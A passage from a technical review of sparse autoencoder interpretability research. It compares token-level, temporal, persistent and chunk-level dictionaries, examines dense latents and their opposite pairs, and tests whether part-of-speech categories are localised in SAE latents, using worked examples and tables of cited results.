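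The network was the same in both cases, so the difference between 76% and 5% comes from the dictionaries. The information about tokens also wasn't lost, but moved from the SAE's latents to the table. Dooms and Wilhelm describe the table as in effect a very sparse set of features. It has a row for each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, while the SAE has 12,288 latents. If we count the rows as latents, about 80% of the enlarged dictionary is token-level.

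### The cost of a feature that lasts a whole passage

A standard SAE cannot represent a passage's topic once for the whole passage. If the passage is about baseball, the SAE has to activate the baseball latent at every token, and the sparsity penalty applies each time.

Suppose the baseball direction is present at strengths of 1.2, 0.8, 0.9, 1.5 and 0.7 on five consecutive tokens. If a latent has a direction of length 1 and the topic's strength on a token is s, the latent's best strength f minimises

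(s − f)² + λf

The solution is f = s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 2, the latent's strengths on the five tokens are 0.2, 0, 0, 0.5 and 0. The topic is present throughout the passage, but the latent fires on only two tokens, in a pattern that looks arbitrary. TopK can have a similar effect, because the topic latent fires on a token only if it is among the K strongest there, and latents for the token itself may displace it.

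If the passages that activate a latent most strongly are all about baseball, "baseball" is a natural label, but it does not explain why the latent fires on some words in a passage and not on others. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) observe in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* that conceptual latents often fire at scattered positions.

The argument doesn't show that a penalty on each token inherently favours token-level latents, since a latent for "the" also incurs the penalty every time it fires. The penalty suppresses whatever is weak on a given token, which will often be the topic. Some of the scatter may also reflect how the network works. Der and colleagues cite evidence that language models store a summary of a sentence at its full stop and information about a name at the name's last token. A latent that fired only at those positions could be an accurate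 description of the network.

Der and colleagues avoid this repetition by averaging the activations over a whole turn of a conversation and training an SAE on the averages. Details that vary from token to token mostly cancel out. In one turn, an assistant gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (the correct answer is 88). The turn-averaged SAE has an active latent for incorrect answers to such puzzles. An ordinary SAE has latents for digits and arithmetic, but they found none for the mistake.

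They chose such examples by hand and labelled the two SAEs differently. The labelling model read whole turns for the turn-averaged SAE but passages with the active tokens marked for the ordinary SAE, which makes token-level labels more likely for the ordinary one. A third, nested SAE allows a fairer comparison with the ordinary SAE because its labels also came from marked tokens. All its latents together reconstruct each token's activation, and half of them must also reconstruct the turn's average. It too had a latent for incorrect answers. Its normalised error on individual tokens was 0.167, close to the ordinary SAE's 0.162. Reconstruction error therefore gives little reason to prefer either SAE, although they can describe the same turn differently.

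### Temporal SAEs and preset levels

The subject of a text usually changes slowly, while grammar changes from word to word. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) builds this assumption into an SAE. It assigns 20% of the latents to a high-level group and the rest to a low-level group. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the high-level group alone and the full dictionary are both trained to reconstruct each activation.

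A further loss term rewards the high-level group for continuity. Let zᵢ be the strengths of the high-level latents on one token and zᵢ′ their strengths on the token before it. For a batch of N such pairs, the loss includes

−(1/N) Σᵢ ln [ exp s(zᵢ, zᵢ′) / Σⱼ exp s(zᵢ, zⱼ′) ]

where s is cosine similarity, plus a matching term with the roles of the two tokens exchanged. Take two pairs from different texts. If each token has a similarity of 0.9 to its own neighbour and 0.1 to the other text's token, this term is ln(1 + e^−0.8), or about 0.37. If the latents had the same strengths on every token, all the similarities would be 1 and the term would be ln 2, about 0.69. The loss therefore favours latents that stay active within a text and change between texts over latents that are always on.

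Bhalla and colleagues tested the result with probes on exam questions. The semantic label was the question's subject, such as European history. The contextual label was which question a token came from, and the syntactic label was the token's part of speech. Temporal SAEs did clearly better than Matryoshka SAEs on semantic and contextual labels and about as well on syntactic ones. The two types of SAE also had similar reconstruction and label scores.

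The contextual result is weak evidence, because the loss directly rewards latents that are similar within one text and different between texts. "Contextual" also means something different here than in the three-level scheme, where it describes a latent whose firing depends on a token's surroundings. The semantic result is more informative, because the high-level latents tend to group history questions together even though the loss doesn't reward the SAE for representing separate texts alike.

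The two groups only partly correspond to meaning and grammar. When Bhalla and colleagues probed them separately, the high-level group was better at identifying subjects and questions, but both groups carried about the same amount of information about parts of speech. They attribute this similarity to the nested training, which pushes the high-level group to learn grammar because it has to reconstruct activations alone.

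Some latents also seem to be in the wrong group. In the paper's notation, the high-level latents come first, which would make them roughly the first 3,300 of 16,000. If the published index numbers follow this order, latent 2,322 ("words related to Colorado or colon") is high-level, while latents 10,213 ("vaccines") and 12,301 ("the concept of life") are low-level.

The balance between kinds of information also depends on the settings. The table shows how probe accuracy on Pythia 160M changed, compared with the standard Temporal SAE, when each probe used five latents:

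| Change | Subject | Question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of latents high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| 10% of latents high-level | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Compare with a random recent token, not the previous one | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Reward similarity without contrasting different texts | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

Changing the group size and comparison token can lower accuracy on grammar by about a tenth of a point and raise accuracy on context by about as much. Accuracy on subjects changes much less unless the contrast between texts is removed, which is another reason to give the semantic result more weight.

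Whether a latent is in the high-level group may also help predict what happens when it is steered, meaning that a researcher strengthens it while the model generates text. Bhalla and colleagues compared 30 Temporal latents with similar ones from Matryoshka SAEs. Steering the Temporal latents changed the subject of the text over a wider range of strengths, while steering the Matryoshka latents more often made the model repeat tokens. This is some evidence of projectibility, since steering played no part in training. But steering activates a latent at every token, which favors latents that the loss has trained to stay active.

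### Learned timescales form a continuum

A preset split assumes that there are two levels. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training determine how long each latent should last. Each latent has a persistence coefficient ρ between 0 and 0.999 and a state h that carries over from one token to the next:

h(t) = ρ h(t − 1) + (1 − ρ) a(t)

Here a(t) is the latent's new strength on token t, and the decoder uses h instead of a. If ρ is 0, the latent behaves like an ordinary one. If ρ is 0.9, a single activation of strength 10 adds 1 to h on the current token, 0.9 on the next and 0.81 on the one after. The sparsity rule limits only new activations, so a latent can keep contributing to the reconstruction without a new activation on every token.

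The learned coefficients vary continuously, as Luo and colleagues emphasise, and do not form separate groups. In Pythia 160M, the median is about 0.14, and roughly 90% of coefficients lie between 0.03 and 0.46. Most latents are at the fast end of this range, and the slow ones form a long tail. Luo and colleagues call the top 1% slow and the bottom 50% fast, which leaves 49% in neither class.

Information about the subject of a text also fades gradually. In a plot based on only the slowest 1% of latents, exam questions form distinct clusters by subject. The clusters become increasingly mixed as the set grows to the slowest 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, with no obvious place to put a boundary.

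If timescale distinguishes the three levels, a latent's level depends on where researchers put the cut-offs. Under a percentile cut-off, 1% of latents count as slow in every network. If the cut-off were a fixed coefficient instead, the share would depend on the model, because the median coefficient rises from 0.125 in Pythia 160M to 0.338 in Pythia 12B.

Distinct kinds can form a continuum in one measurement. The heights of adult men and women overlap in a continuous range, for example, but other properties distinguish the two groups. Latents might form clearer groups if researchers measured several properties at once. But existing evidence gives little support to the preset groups. Luo and colleagues measured how long activations stayed aligned with a latent's direction after it fired, and this measure did not clearly separate the high-level and low-level groups of a Temporal SAE.

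The distribution of coefficients was nearly the same for five ways of initialising them and changed only slightly when the training sequences grew from 32 to 512 tokens. This shows that training reliably produces a similar mix of timescales, but not that the same latents are slow each time.

Even the slow latents' states decay quickly. The largest coefficient among the paper's Pythia examples is 0.70, at which a state loses half its strength in about two tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, the largest is 0.92, at which this takes about eight tokens. A latent that tracks a subject over hundreds of tokens must therefore activate repeatedly, and Luo and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the long tracking.

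Slow latents fire disproportionately on punctuation and conjunctions, but their states, which accumulate those activations, carry information about the subject. A judge might therefore classify some of these latents as token-level when looking only at where they fire, but not when considering their states.

Luo and colleagues tested whether an ordinary SAE already contains the slow group by adding memory to a trained BatchTopK SAE for Gemma without retraining its encoder. They then measured how well a probe could identify the subject at each token of a text that switched between subjects. A score of 0.5 is chance level. The 1% of latents was selected at random, except in the last two rows, where it is the 1% with the highest coefficients.

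| SAE | 1% of latents | All latents | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.52 | 0.79 | 73% |
| BatchTopK, every coefficient set to 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 25–33% |
| BatchTopK, coefficients learned afterwards | 0.55 | 0.81 | 73% |
| Persistent SAE | 0.80 | 0.83 | 73% |

The ordinary dictionary already contains most of the information about subjects, but it is spread over many latents. Giving all its latents a long memory makes subjects easier to identify than in the Persistent SAE, but makes reconstruction much worse. The Persistent SAE differs in that 1% of its latents identify subjects nearly as well as the full set. The new objective therefore concentrated most of the existing information in a small group of latents.

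### A census of chunk-level SAEs

Timescale is only an indirect measure of abstraction. Wang and colleagues compared objectives more directly by having a judge apply the same rubric to latents from each SAE. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using the same billion tokens for each. Their own designs process chunks of 32 to 512 tokens:

- Mean-Chunk rebuilds the average activation of a chunk.
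- Cross-Chunk uses one chunk's average to predict the average of its neighbour in the same document.
- Joint-Chunk does both.

For the census, they drew 1,000 latents at random from each dictionary, and a language model graded each latent on their three-grade rubric with its source SAE hidden. A latent counted as a concept only if it received the top grade, which required that one idea fit at least six of ten passages and that no surface rule be sufficient. The ten passages all came from different documents, and the instructions did not allow vague topical similarity to count as a concept.

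| SAE | Latents that passed |
|---|---|
| Mean-Chunk | 34.8% |
| Joint-Chunk, three settings | 29.5–34.4% |
| BatchTopK | 17.2% |
| Temporal | 16.8% |

With samples of 1,000, chance variation is only two or three percentage points, so the difference between the chunk-level and token-level SAEs is real under this rubric. Changing the training objective can double the share of abstract latents in the same layer of the same network.

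The Temporal result is surprising because the design is partly meant to recover more meaning. It may have concentrated semantic latents in the high-level group without increasing their number. The census could also have missed some of them, since its rubric requires one idea in six of ten passages, which may be hard for a latent that also carries grammar to meet. In either case, two objectives that are both meant to find abstract features give different estimates of how common those features are.

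Mean-Chunk's larger share of concepts did not make it better at every task that seems to require them. Wang and colleagues tested whether arXiv papers with similar latent strengths came from the same field, using papers from eight fields. With Mean-Chunk, 66.6% of a paper's ten nearest neighbours were from its own field, compared with 66.7% for BatchTopK and 70.6% for Cross-Chunk.

Cross-Chunk did best at finding another passage from the same document when the two passages shared few words. The right passage was among its top five candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE. But Cross-Chunk was trained to predict a neighbouring passage, so this test is close to its training task. The result for scientific fields is better evidence because field labels were not used in training.

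### Separating meaning from wording

An abstract latent should respond to an idea when its usual wording is absent, and should not respond to the wording alone. Wang and colleagues tested this with five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking, which means revising a choice after meeting an obstacle. They proceeded as follows:

1. For each SAE, choose the latent that best detects each kind of reasoning, and fix the strength that counts as a detection.
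2. Rewrite new passages so that the reasoning remains but familiar cues such as "wait" are gone.
3. Write other passages that keep the cues but contain no such reasoning.
4. Test the chosen latents on both sets without adjusting them.

Mean-Chunk's latent detected 66% of the backtracking passages without cues, while the latents from BatchTopK and the Temporal SAE each detected fewer than 5%. Wang and colleagues also averaged two rates over all five kinds of reasoning: how often a latent fired on reasoning without cues, and how often it did not fire on cues without reasoning. Three Joint-Chunk settings scored between 59.2% and 64.0%, BatchTopK 46.6% and the Temporal SAE 25.9%. A latent that never fired would score 50%, since it would miss all the reasoning but never fire on cues alone. The Temporal SAE's latents had detected the most reasoning in the original passages but scored far below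 50% on this measure, which suggests that they were mainly responding to words.

However, the test puts the token-level SAEs at a disadvantage. The cues included words that had activated the BatchTopK and Temporal latents, and the rewriting removed those words from one set of passages and kept them in the other. It did not do the same for any words that might activate the Mean-Chunk latents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they built the test around the token-level SAEs, and argue that it reflects a practical need to find reasoning that lacks obvious cues. A fairer comparison would remove the words that activate each SAE's latents.

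Part of the difference between token-level and chunk-level SAEs comes from how researchers score the latents. Combining BatchTopK's activation strengths over the same 128-token chunks and resetting its threshold lowered its latent's detection rate on the original backtracking passages by 31 percentage points, but raised the rate at which it correctly rejected passages containing only cues by 24 points.

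### Uncovered or imposed

One reading of these results is that the standard objective hid abstract structure and the new ones uncovered it. The results for exam subjects and for reasoning without cues support this, because neither follows directly from the loss. The ordinary SAE in the persistence experiment also contained information about subjects that could not be read from any small group of its latents.

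The other reading is that each objective imposes the category that researchers later report. Some of the separation between levels is indeed a matter of arithmetic. For any list of activations with average x̄, each activation xₜ splits exactly into two parts:

xₜ = x̄ + (xₜ − x̄)

One part is constant over the passage and the other varies from token to token. An SAE trained on the averages can only represent passages, whether or not the network uses the distinction between the two parts.

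Averages may also reveal topics that the network never learned. Suppose every token had a fixed random vector. The average over a passage would then depend only on how often each token occurred, and older topic models can sort documents by subject from word counts alone. An SAE trained on these averages might well find a baseball latent. It would have more difficulty finding a backtracking latent, because passages with and without backtracking can contain the same words.

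Four controls would help to decide between the readings:

- Apply the census to chunk-level SAEs trained on an untrained copy of the network. If a third of the latents still passed as concepts, the share would mostly reflect the text and the averaging.
- Train the new SAEs on documents assembled from unrelated sentences. Slow latents that appeared even there would be products of the objective. Luo and colleagues used such documents to test ordinary SAEs, and found that activations stayed aligned with a latent's direction for much longer in natural documents.
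- Rewrite passages to separate ideas from words, using each SAE's own triggers.
- Change a latent's strength and check whether later layers use it as a passage-level variable. An effect on the output alone would not be enough, since the giraffe latent would have one too.

The evidence so far suggests that activations contain information about subjects, and probably about some kinds of reasoning, and that several objectives can recover it. The objective strongly affects how that information is grouped into latents, and has an even greater effect on the proportions of token-level, contextual and abstract latents. Those proportions also depend on the cut-offs and the rubric.

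## Dense features: a suspected artifact that tracks the model

Latents can be sorted by how often they fire just by counting, without the judge and rubric needed to sort them into token-level, contextual and abstract. Most latents fire on well under 1% of tokens, but many SAEs also contain some that fire on more than 10%, which researchers call dense. These looked like a defect, because an SAE should describe each activation with a few rarely used latents, and the passages that activate a dense latent often have no obvious subject in common. Some researchers suspected that dense latents were just noise from training.

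Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, mostly using public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They conclude that dense latents reflect signals that are active in the model much of the time, though they acknowledge some may be noisy mixtures of rarer features.

### Removing the dense subspace

Their main experiment used the model's last layer, layer 25:

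1. Train a TopK SAE on activations from web text and pick out the dense latents.
2. Find the subspace that the directions of these latents span, and remove the part of every activation that lies in it.
3. Train a new SAE on what is left and count its dense latents.
4. For comparison, do the same with an equal number of ordinary latents.

The new SAE developed few dense latents, but it should have developed its own set if training produced them regardless of the data. Removing ordinary latents did not reduce the number of dense latents in this way. That number also levelled off early in training, so dense latents do not appear only after the SAE has run out of better ways to improve.

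The comparison with ordinary latents is a good control, but removing the dense latents probably took more variance out of the activations, because a latent that fires on a fifth of all tokens usually accounts for more variance than one that fires on a thousandth. A stricter control would remove an equal amount of variance from elsewhere in the activations.

The experiment is stronger evidence for the subspace than for the individual latents. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper with nearly the same title, reports that SAEs with different random seeds learn the same dense subspace but not the same dense latents. Gerasimov and colleagues saw a similar pattern among unstable latents in GPT-2. The likely reason in both cases is that different pairs of latents in one plane can reconstruct the same activation equally well. Dense latents are especially prone to this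 ambiguity because they are often active together.

Dense subspaces also resemble each other across layers. Sun and colleagues used a separate SAE for each layer and measured the angles between the dense subspaces at different layers. The angles were small among layers 0 to 4 and among layers 10 to 22, while subspaces built from 100 randomly chosen ordinary latents were nearly at right angles for every pair of layers. Some similarity is expected because each transformer layer adds to the activation it receives and passes the result on, but this applies to ordinary latents too.

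Still, an SAE's settings can produce dense latents of another sort. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small developed many dense latents at K = 256, and especially at K = 512. GPT-2 Small's activations have only 768 dimensions, so an SAE with that many active latents can reconstruct them well by learning the directions of greatest variance and using them nearly all the time. The latents at K = 512 also seemed noticeably harder to interpret. The number of dense latents therefore depends on K as well as on the network.

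### Why dense latents come in opposite pairs

Most dense latents have a partner that points in almost exactly the opposite direction and never fires at the same time. Sun and colleagues measured how opposed two latents are with a score that approaches 1 only if their encoder directions are nearly opposite and their decoder directions are too. High scores correlated with high density in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and in GPT-2 as well as Gemma.

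The pairing arises because in most SAEs a latent's strength cannot be negative. Suppose the model has a variable along a single direction d that is positive on some tokens and negative on others. One latent can only add d, so the SAE needs another to add −d.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives when two latents give a lower L1 penalty than one, for an SAE with an ideal encoder that reconstructs a single variable. Training can set the SAE's constant term to whatever value minimizes the penalty, which is proportional to the latents' average total strength. Suppose the variable is equally often 0, 1 and 2. With the constant at 0, one latent represents it with strengths of 0, 1 and 2, which average 1. With the constant at 1, the SAE needs one latent for moving up and another for moving down, but each has a strength of 1 on a third of the tokens, so their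 combined average is 2/3 and the penalty is lower. If the variable is instead 0 on 60% of tokens and 1 on the rest, the best constant is 0 and one latent is enough, with an average strength of 0.4.

In general, the best constant is the variable's median. When the penalty is small, a variable that is at its minimum more than half the time gets one latent, and any other variable gets a pair of opposite latents. Neither latent in a pair fires on more than half of the tokens, and Dorrell notes that this matches the densities Sun and colleagues observed.

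So the axis comes from the network, but the SAE splits it in two because of its rule against negative strengths. An SAE without that rule doesn't need to split it. *AbsTopK* (2025) introduces a version of TopK that keeps the K strengths with the largest absolute values, including negative ones, so one latent can represent opposing concepts. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each latent separate learned thresholds for positive and negative evidence. The paper argues that the usual rule uses two dictionary entries for every two-way axis and breaks a coherent direction into mutually exclusive units.

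The pairing also affects which latents count as dense. If a variable is positive on 12% of tokens, negative on 8% and zero otherwise, an ordinary SAE represents it with one dense latent and one below the 10% threshold for density. A signed SAE would represent it with one latent active on 20% of tokens.

### Six proposed classes

Sun and colleagues sorted dense latents by what they seem to do, with an automated test for each class:

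| Class | What a member seems to track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Place in a sentence, paragraph or whole text | Rank correlation with the relevant boundary stronger than 0.4 in either direction |
| Context-binding | Whichever subject is current in a passage | Steering moves the model's text to the intended subject more than 75% of the time |
| Nullspace | How confident the next prediction should be | More than 0.2 of the encoder's weight lies in the ten directions that affect token scores least |
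| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | These word classes predict its firing with an AUC above 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5 |
| Principal-component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with that direction |

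Sun and colleagues describe the thresholds as reasonable choices for illustration. The tests draw on different evidence (the input, the output weights, an intervention and the geometry), so one latent can pass two of them. Sun and colleagues then classify it by a fixed order of priority, with alphabet ahead of nullspace and principal-component last. The scheme accounts for less than half of the dense latents. It also has no category for latents that fire on numeric data, which *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* lists among its examples.

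#### Position

There is good evidence that position latents respond to something in the text. One at layer 5 activates at the beginnings of paragraphs but not at line breaks that the researchers inserted for formatting, so it does not simply detect the newline character. Other researchers had also found position signals in language models without relying on this classification. The evidence for subdividing position latents is weaker, because those that track sentences are hard to tell apart from those that track paragraphs. Sun and colleagues suggest that a latent may combine the two, which would fit an SAE that finds the right plane but whose training does little to favor the model's own axes within it.

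#### Context-binding

A context-binding latent fires on different subjects in different documents. In one document, a latent at layer 13 fires on children's mental health, and its opposite fires on mentions of a podcast. In another, the same latent fires on a restaurant chain's promotions, and its opposite fires on financial measures. Such latents also tend to stay active over long stretches of text.

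The usual labelling method handles these dense features badly because it collects passages from many documents. When a language model labelled a layer 12 latent from five examples in a single document, it produced specific descriptions, such as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet. It produced vague ones, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts", when the five examples came from different documents. The latent therefore looks like noise if it is expected to have one label for all contexts.

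Steering gives evidence that the model uses these directions. Sun and colleagues gave Gemma at least 400 tokens of a document and noted which phrases activated each member of a pair. They then removed the pair's contribution, added one member at twice its earlier strength, and let the model continue the text. A second language model judged which member's phrases the continuation resembled more. Steering with the layer 13 pair had the intended effect 81.5% of the time.

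That figure overstates the independent evidence, because a latent has to pass the steering test to join the class. If the same pair passed again on new documents, that would count as a successful prediction. Sun and colleagues also say they cannot easily rule out that the latent stands for a single abstract feature that people do not recognise. Even so, this class shows why density and a poor label are weak evidence of an artifact.

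#### Nullspace

Nullspace latents come closest to having a known mechanism. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by a matrix that gives every possible next token a score. Nullspace latents use directions in the activation that hardly affect these scores, but switching these latents off changed the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how spread out the probabilities are.

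Normalisation makes this possible, because the model rescales the activation to a standard size before computing the scores. Suppose the useful part of the activation has length 3 and puts one token's score 2 above that of its only rival. If the model adds 4 units in a direction that has no direct effect on any token's score, the total length rises to 5. Rescaling then shrinks the useful part to three fifths of its former size, so the lead falls to 1.2 and the favoured token's probability drops from 88% to 77%.

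Earlier work had identified entropy directions that are always active, so different methods agree to some extent on this class. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, another workshop paper, also connects dense latents to a part of the output matrix that earlier research had linked to the model's internal computation.

#### Alphabet

The alphabet class is defined by its members' effect on the output, not by how often they fire. At layer 25, 114 latents meet this definition, but only 21 of them are dense, and they make up about 20% of the dense latents in that layer. The other 93 have the same kind of effect but fire less often.

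Some alphabet latents promote many short tokens that begin with "b" or "c", while others promote longer tokens beginning with "br" or "cu". Sun and colleagues attribute this range to feature splitting. If they are right, changing the dictionary size could move an alphabet latent across the 10% density threshold without any change in the network. "Promotes tokens with the same first letter" is therefore a better candidate for a real category than "dense alphabet latent". The evidence for this effect is also fairly direct, because a latent's output at the last layer goes almost straight into the token scores.

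#### Meaningful-word

Sun and colleagues first tried to predict dense latents from ordinary grammatical categories, using about 200,000 tokens of labelled text, but even broad categories did not work well enough. They then merged five categories into "meaningful words", which predicted many latents in early layers with an AUC of about 0.8. Because they adjusted the category until it fitted, this score is weaker evidence of projectibility than a test on a category fixed in advance.

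One pair at layer 2 does not fit neatly either. One latent in the pair fires on words that carry much of the meaning. Its opposite fires on words like "the" and "in", but also on proper nouns, which belong to the merged category. Another latent, at layer 3, fires selectively on proper nouns.

The number of dense latents also depends on the density threshold. In the first five layers, the number with densities just above 5% or 10% fluctuates from layer to layer, and these are largely the latents related to parts of speech. The fluctuations disappear at thresholds of 20% and 30%, and Sun and colleagues attribute them to variation in SAE training. No intervention shows that the model uses the distinction between parts of speech. An untrained network would be a useful control, because a latent can separate nouns from function words by recognising individual tokens.

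#### Principal-component

In the SAEs that Sun and colleagues examined, one pair of opposite latents reconstructs most of the direction of greatest variance. Changing the dictionary size or the number of active latents did not remove the pair or add many others. Delisle and Tan partly replicated this in their own SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Two latents were closely aligned with this direction, and such latents appeared in every training run.

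But the class does not extend to most other models. Of the ten language models Delisle and Tan studied, four had exactly one closely aligned latent and five had none. In those five, the SAE rebuilds the direction only from the unstable, partly aligned latents described earlier. The sparsity rule also matters. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to their TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the average number of fairly well aligned latents rose from about 2 to 10 per dictionary, and the share that returned fell from 95% to 71%.

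These latents are not always dense. In Llama 3.1 8B, the partly aligned ones fire almost exclusively on the first position of a text, where the model's massive activations occur. Leaving out that position reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, so whether Llama has such a direction for an SAE to reconstruct depends on which tokens researchers include. In Qwen 2.5 7B, leaving out the first position makes almost no difference.

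The direction has a function. Massive activations draw attention to particular tokens, called attention sinks. The principal-component class therefore reflects a real mechanism, but how many latents it contains and whether they recur depend on the model and the SAE.

### Removing dense latents from the dictionary

If dense latents were only noise, a better training objective should get rid of them at little cost. Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Lewis Smith tried this in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*. The standard JumpReLU penalty charges for the average number of active latents, so it makes no difference whether two latents each fire on 25% of tokens or one fires on 49% and the other on 1%. They added a term that grows with the square of each latent's firing frequency p:

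penalty ∝ Σᵢ (pᵢ + pᵢ²/p₀)

If p₀ is 0.1, a latent that fires on 40% of tokens adds 0.4 + 1.6 = 2.0 to the penalty, while four latents that each fire on 10% add 0.8 in total. In an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, the new penalty largely eliminated dense latents. Reconstruction was slightly worse, and the labels scored about as well or better.

A commenter on the post objected that dense latents might be the axes of a subspace that the model uses most of the time. If so, splitting them into rarer latents could raise the label scores while making the dictionary a less accurate description of the model. The subspace-removal experiment supports this objection, and Sun and colleagues cite it as a reason not to use a penalty to remove dense latents.

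A newer design gives the dense part a place of its own. In 2026, Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, added a small linear component alongside the SAE:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + UVx

Here V reduces the activation x to 24 numbers, and U turns them back into a full-size vector. These numbers can be positive or negative and have no sparsity penalty, so a signed variable does not need two latents. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this method reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. The remaining latents also predicted concepts better at the same sparsity.

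The model depends heavily on the absorbed part. Removing it raised next-token prediction loss to 7.5 times its usual value. Removing the 24 directions of greatest variance raised the loss to only 2.8 times, although Deng and colleagues describe the two subspaces as geometrically almost identical. Variance alone is therefore a poor guide to what the model depends on in this region. Removing the absorbed part also reduced accuracy at classifying exam questions by topic from 98.7% to chance, while switching off 2,048 topic-related latents barely changed it. General damage to the model might partly explain the fall to chance, but the contrast suggests that ordinary latents hold only a redundant copy of the topic information.

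This suggests more strongly that the dense subspace belongs to the network, but it weakens the case that dense latents are the subspace's units. The same information can be represented by pairs of opposite latents, by many rarer latents, or by 24 numbers with no latents at all. A class such as nullspace can apply across these representations only if researchers define it by a direction's effect on the model's predictions rather than by how often a latent fires.

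## Parts of speech: a category defined before the features were found

Parts of speech allow a stricter test than "meaningful words", "contextual" or "abstract" because grammarians defined them long before anyone trained an SAE. Sun and colleagues formed "meaningful words" by merging grammatical categories until they fitted the dense latents, and researchers defined "contextual" and "abstract" after reading what latents respond to.

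Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Meta's Llama 3 8B in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*. They used EleutherAI's public SAE *sae-llama-3-8b-32x*, which has 131,072 latents, mainly at layer 30, close to the model's output. Their text was GUM, an English treebank (a collection of grammatically annotated sentences) with 252,284 words and punctuation marks from news, academic writing, social media and other sources. Each word or punctuation mark has one of 17 part-of-speech tags. If Llama splits a word into several tokens, the latents active on the first token represent the whole word.

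Universal Dependencies' *Universal POS tags* sorts the 17 tags into six open classes (such as nouns and verbs), eight closed classes (such as determiners and conjunctions), and three others. Open classes gain new words easily, while closed classes have few members and seldom change.

The tags are independent of the SAE, but they are partly conventional. According to Universal Dependencies' *UD English GUM*, software converts them from tags that GUM's annotators assign under a different scheme. Linguists also disagree about whether such categories are natural kinds. Martin Haspelmath denies that language has any natural kinds, and Spike (2020) argues against him in *Fifty shades of grue*. Huang, Bekemeier and colleagues (2026) point out that a tag combines several things, including the kind of meaning a word's root has and the word's job in its sentence. "Sleeping" has the same root in "she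 is sleeping" and "a sleeping baby" but does a different job. A latent that tracked only one of the things a tag combines would match the tags poorly but could still reflect something real.

### Recoverable and localised categories

For each tag, Bondielli and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish its tokens from all others. The probe multiplies each latent's strength by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A penalty sets most coefficients to zero. The probes worked well for most tags, especially closed classes and punctuation. Among the open classes, they worked best for nouns and verbs.

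These results show that the tags are recoverable, meaning that a classifier with access to the whole dictionary can predict them. Bhalla and colleagues' syntactic probes on Temporal SAEs support the same kind of claim. A category can be recoverable without being localised, meaning carried by a small, identifiable part of the dictionary. The noun probe gave non-zero coefficients to 10,043 latents.

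To find out how few latents would do, Bondielli and colleagues used a measure of coverage:

1. Rank the latents that count in favour of a tag, starting with the largest coefficient.
2. Take the top k latents and find the share of the tag's tokens on which at least one of them is active.
3. Increase k until this share reaches 95%. The smallest k that does so is k*.

Suppose a text has 20 coordinating conjunctions: 12 cases of "and", five of "or", two of "but" and one of "nor". The probe's top four latents might cover them like this:

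| Rank | Fires on | Covered so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "and" | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| 2 | "and" at the start of a sentence | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| 3 | "or" and "nor" | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| 4 | "but" | 20 of 20 (100%) |

Here k* is 4, although three latents would be enough, because the second-ranked latent is redundant. None of the four responds to conjunctions as a class, so a low k* does not mean that the dictionary contains the grammatical category.

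### Results by tag

Bondielli and colleagues pooled the 17 groups into a set of 498 latents, 12% of which belong to more than one group. They trained a single classifier to choose among all the tags using only this set. The table gives its F1 score for each tag. The last column is the average number of groups, including the tag's own, with at least one active latent on a held-out token. The group sizes and the last column are calculated from percentages and ratios in the paper.

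| Tag | k* | F1 | Groups active |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open classes** | | | |
| Noun | 34 | 0.90 | 2.8 |
| Interjection | 38 | 0.52 | 9.9 |
| Verb | 52 | 0.90 | 3.1 |
| Proper noun | 60 | 0.83 | 3.6 |
| Adverb | 72 | 0.81 | 4.4 |
| Adjective | 81 | 0.85 | 3.1 |
| **Closed classes** | | | |
| Coordinating conjunction ("and") | 4 | 0.96 | 3.7 |
| Particle ("not") | 8 | 0.88 | 3.1 |
| Determiner ("the") | 11 | 0.94 | 2.8 |
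| Numeral | 12 | 0.90 | 2.9 |
| Adposition ("in") | 16 | 0.91 | 2.8 |
| Subordinating conjunction ("if") | 17 | 0.75 | 4.4 |
| Pronoun | 20 | 0.94 | 4.3 |
| Auxiliary verb | 28 | 0.92 | 3.2 |
| **Other** | | | |
| Punctuation | 7 | 0.96 | 2.8 |
| Symbol | 26 | 0.49 | 3.0 |
| Unclassified | 82 | 0.24 | 6.0 |

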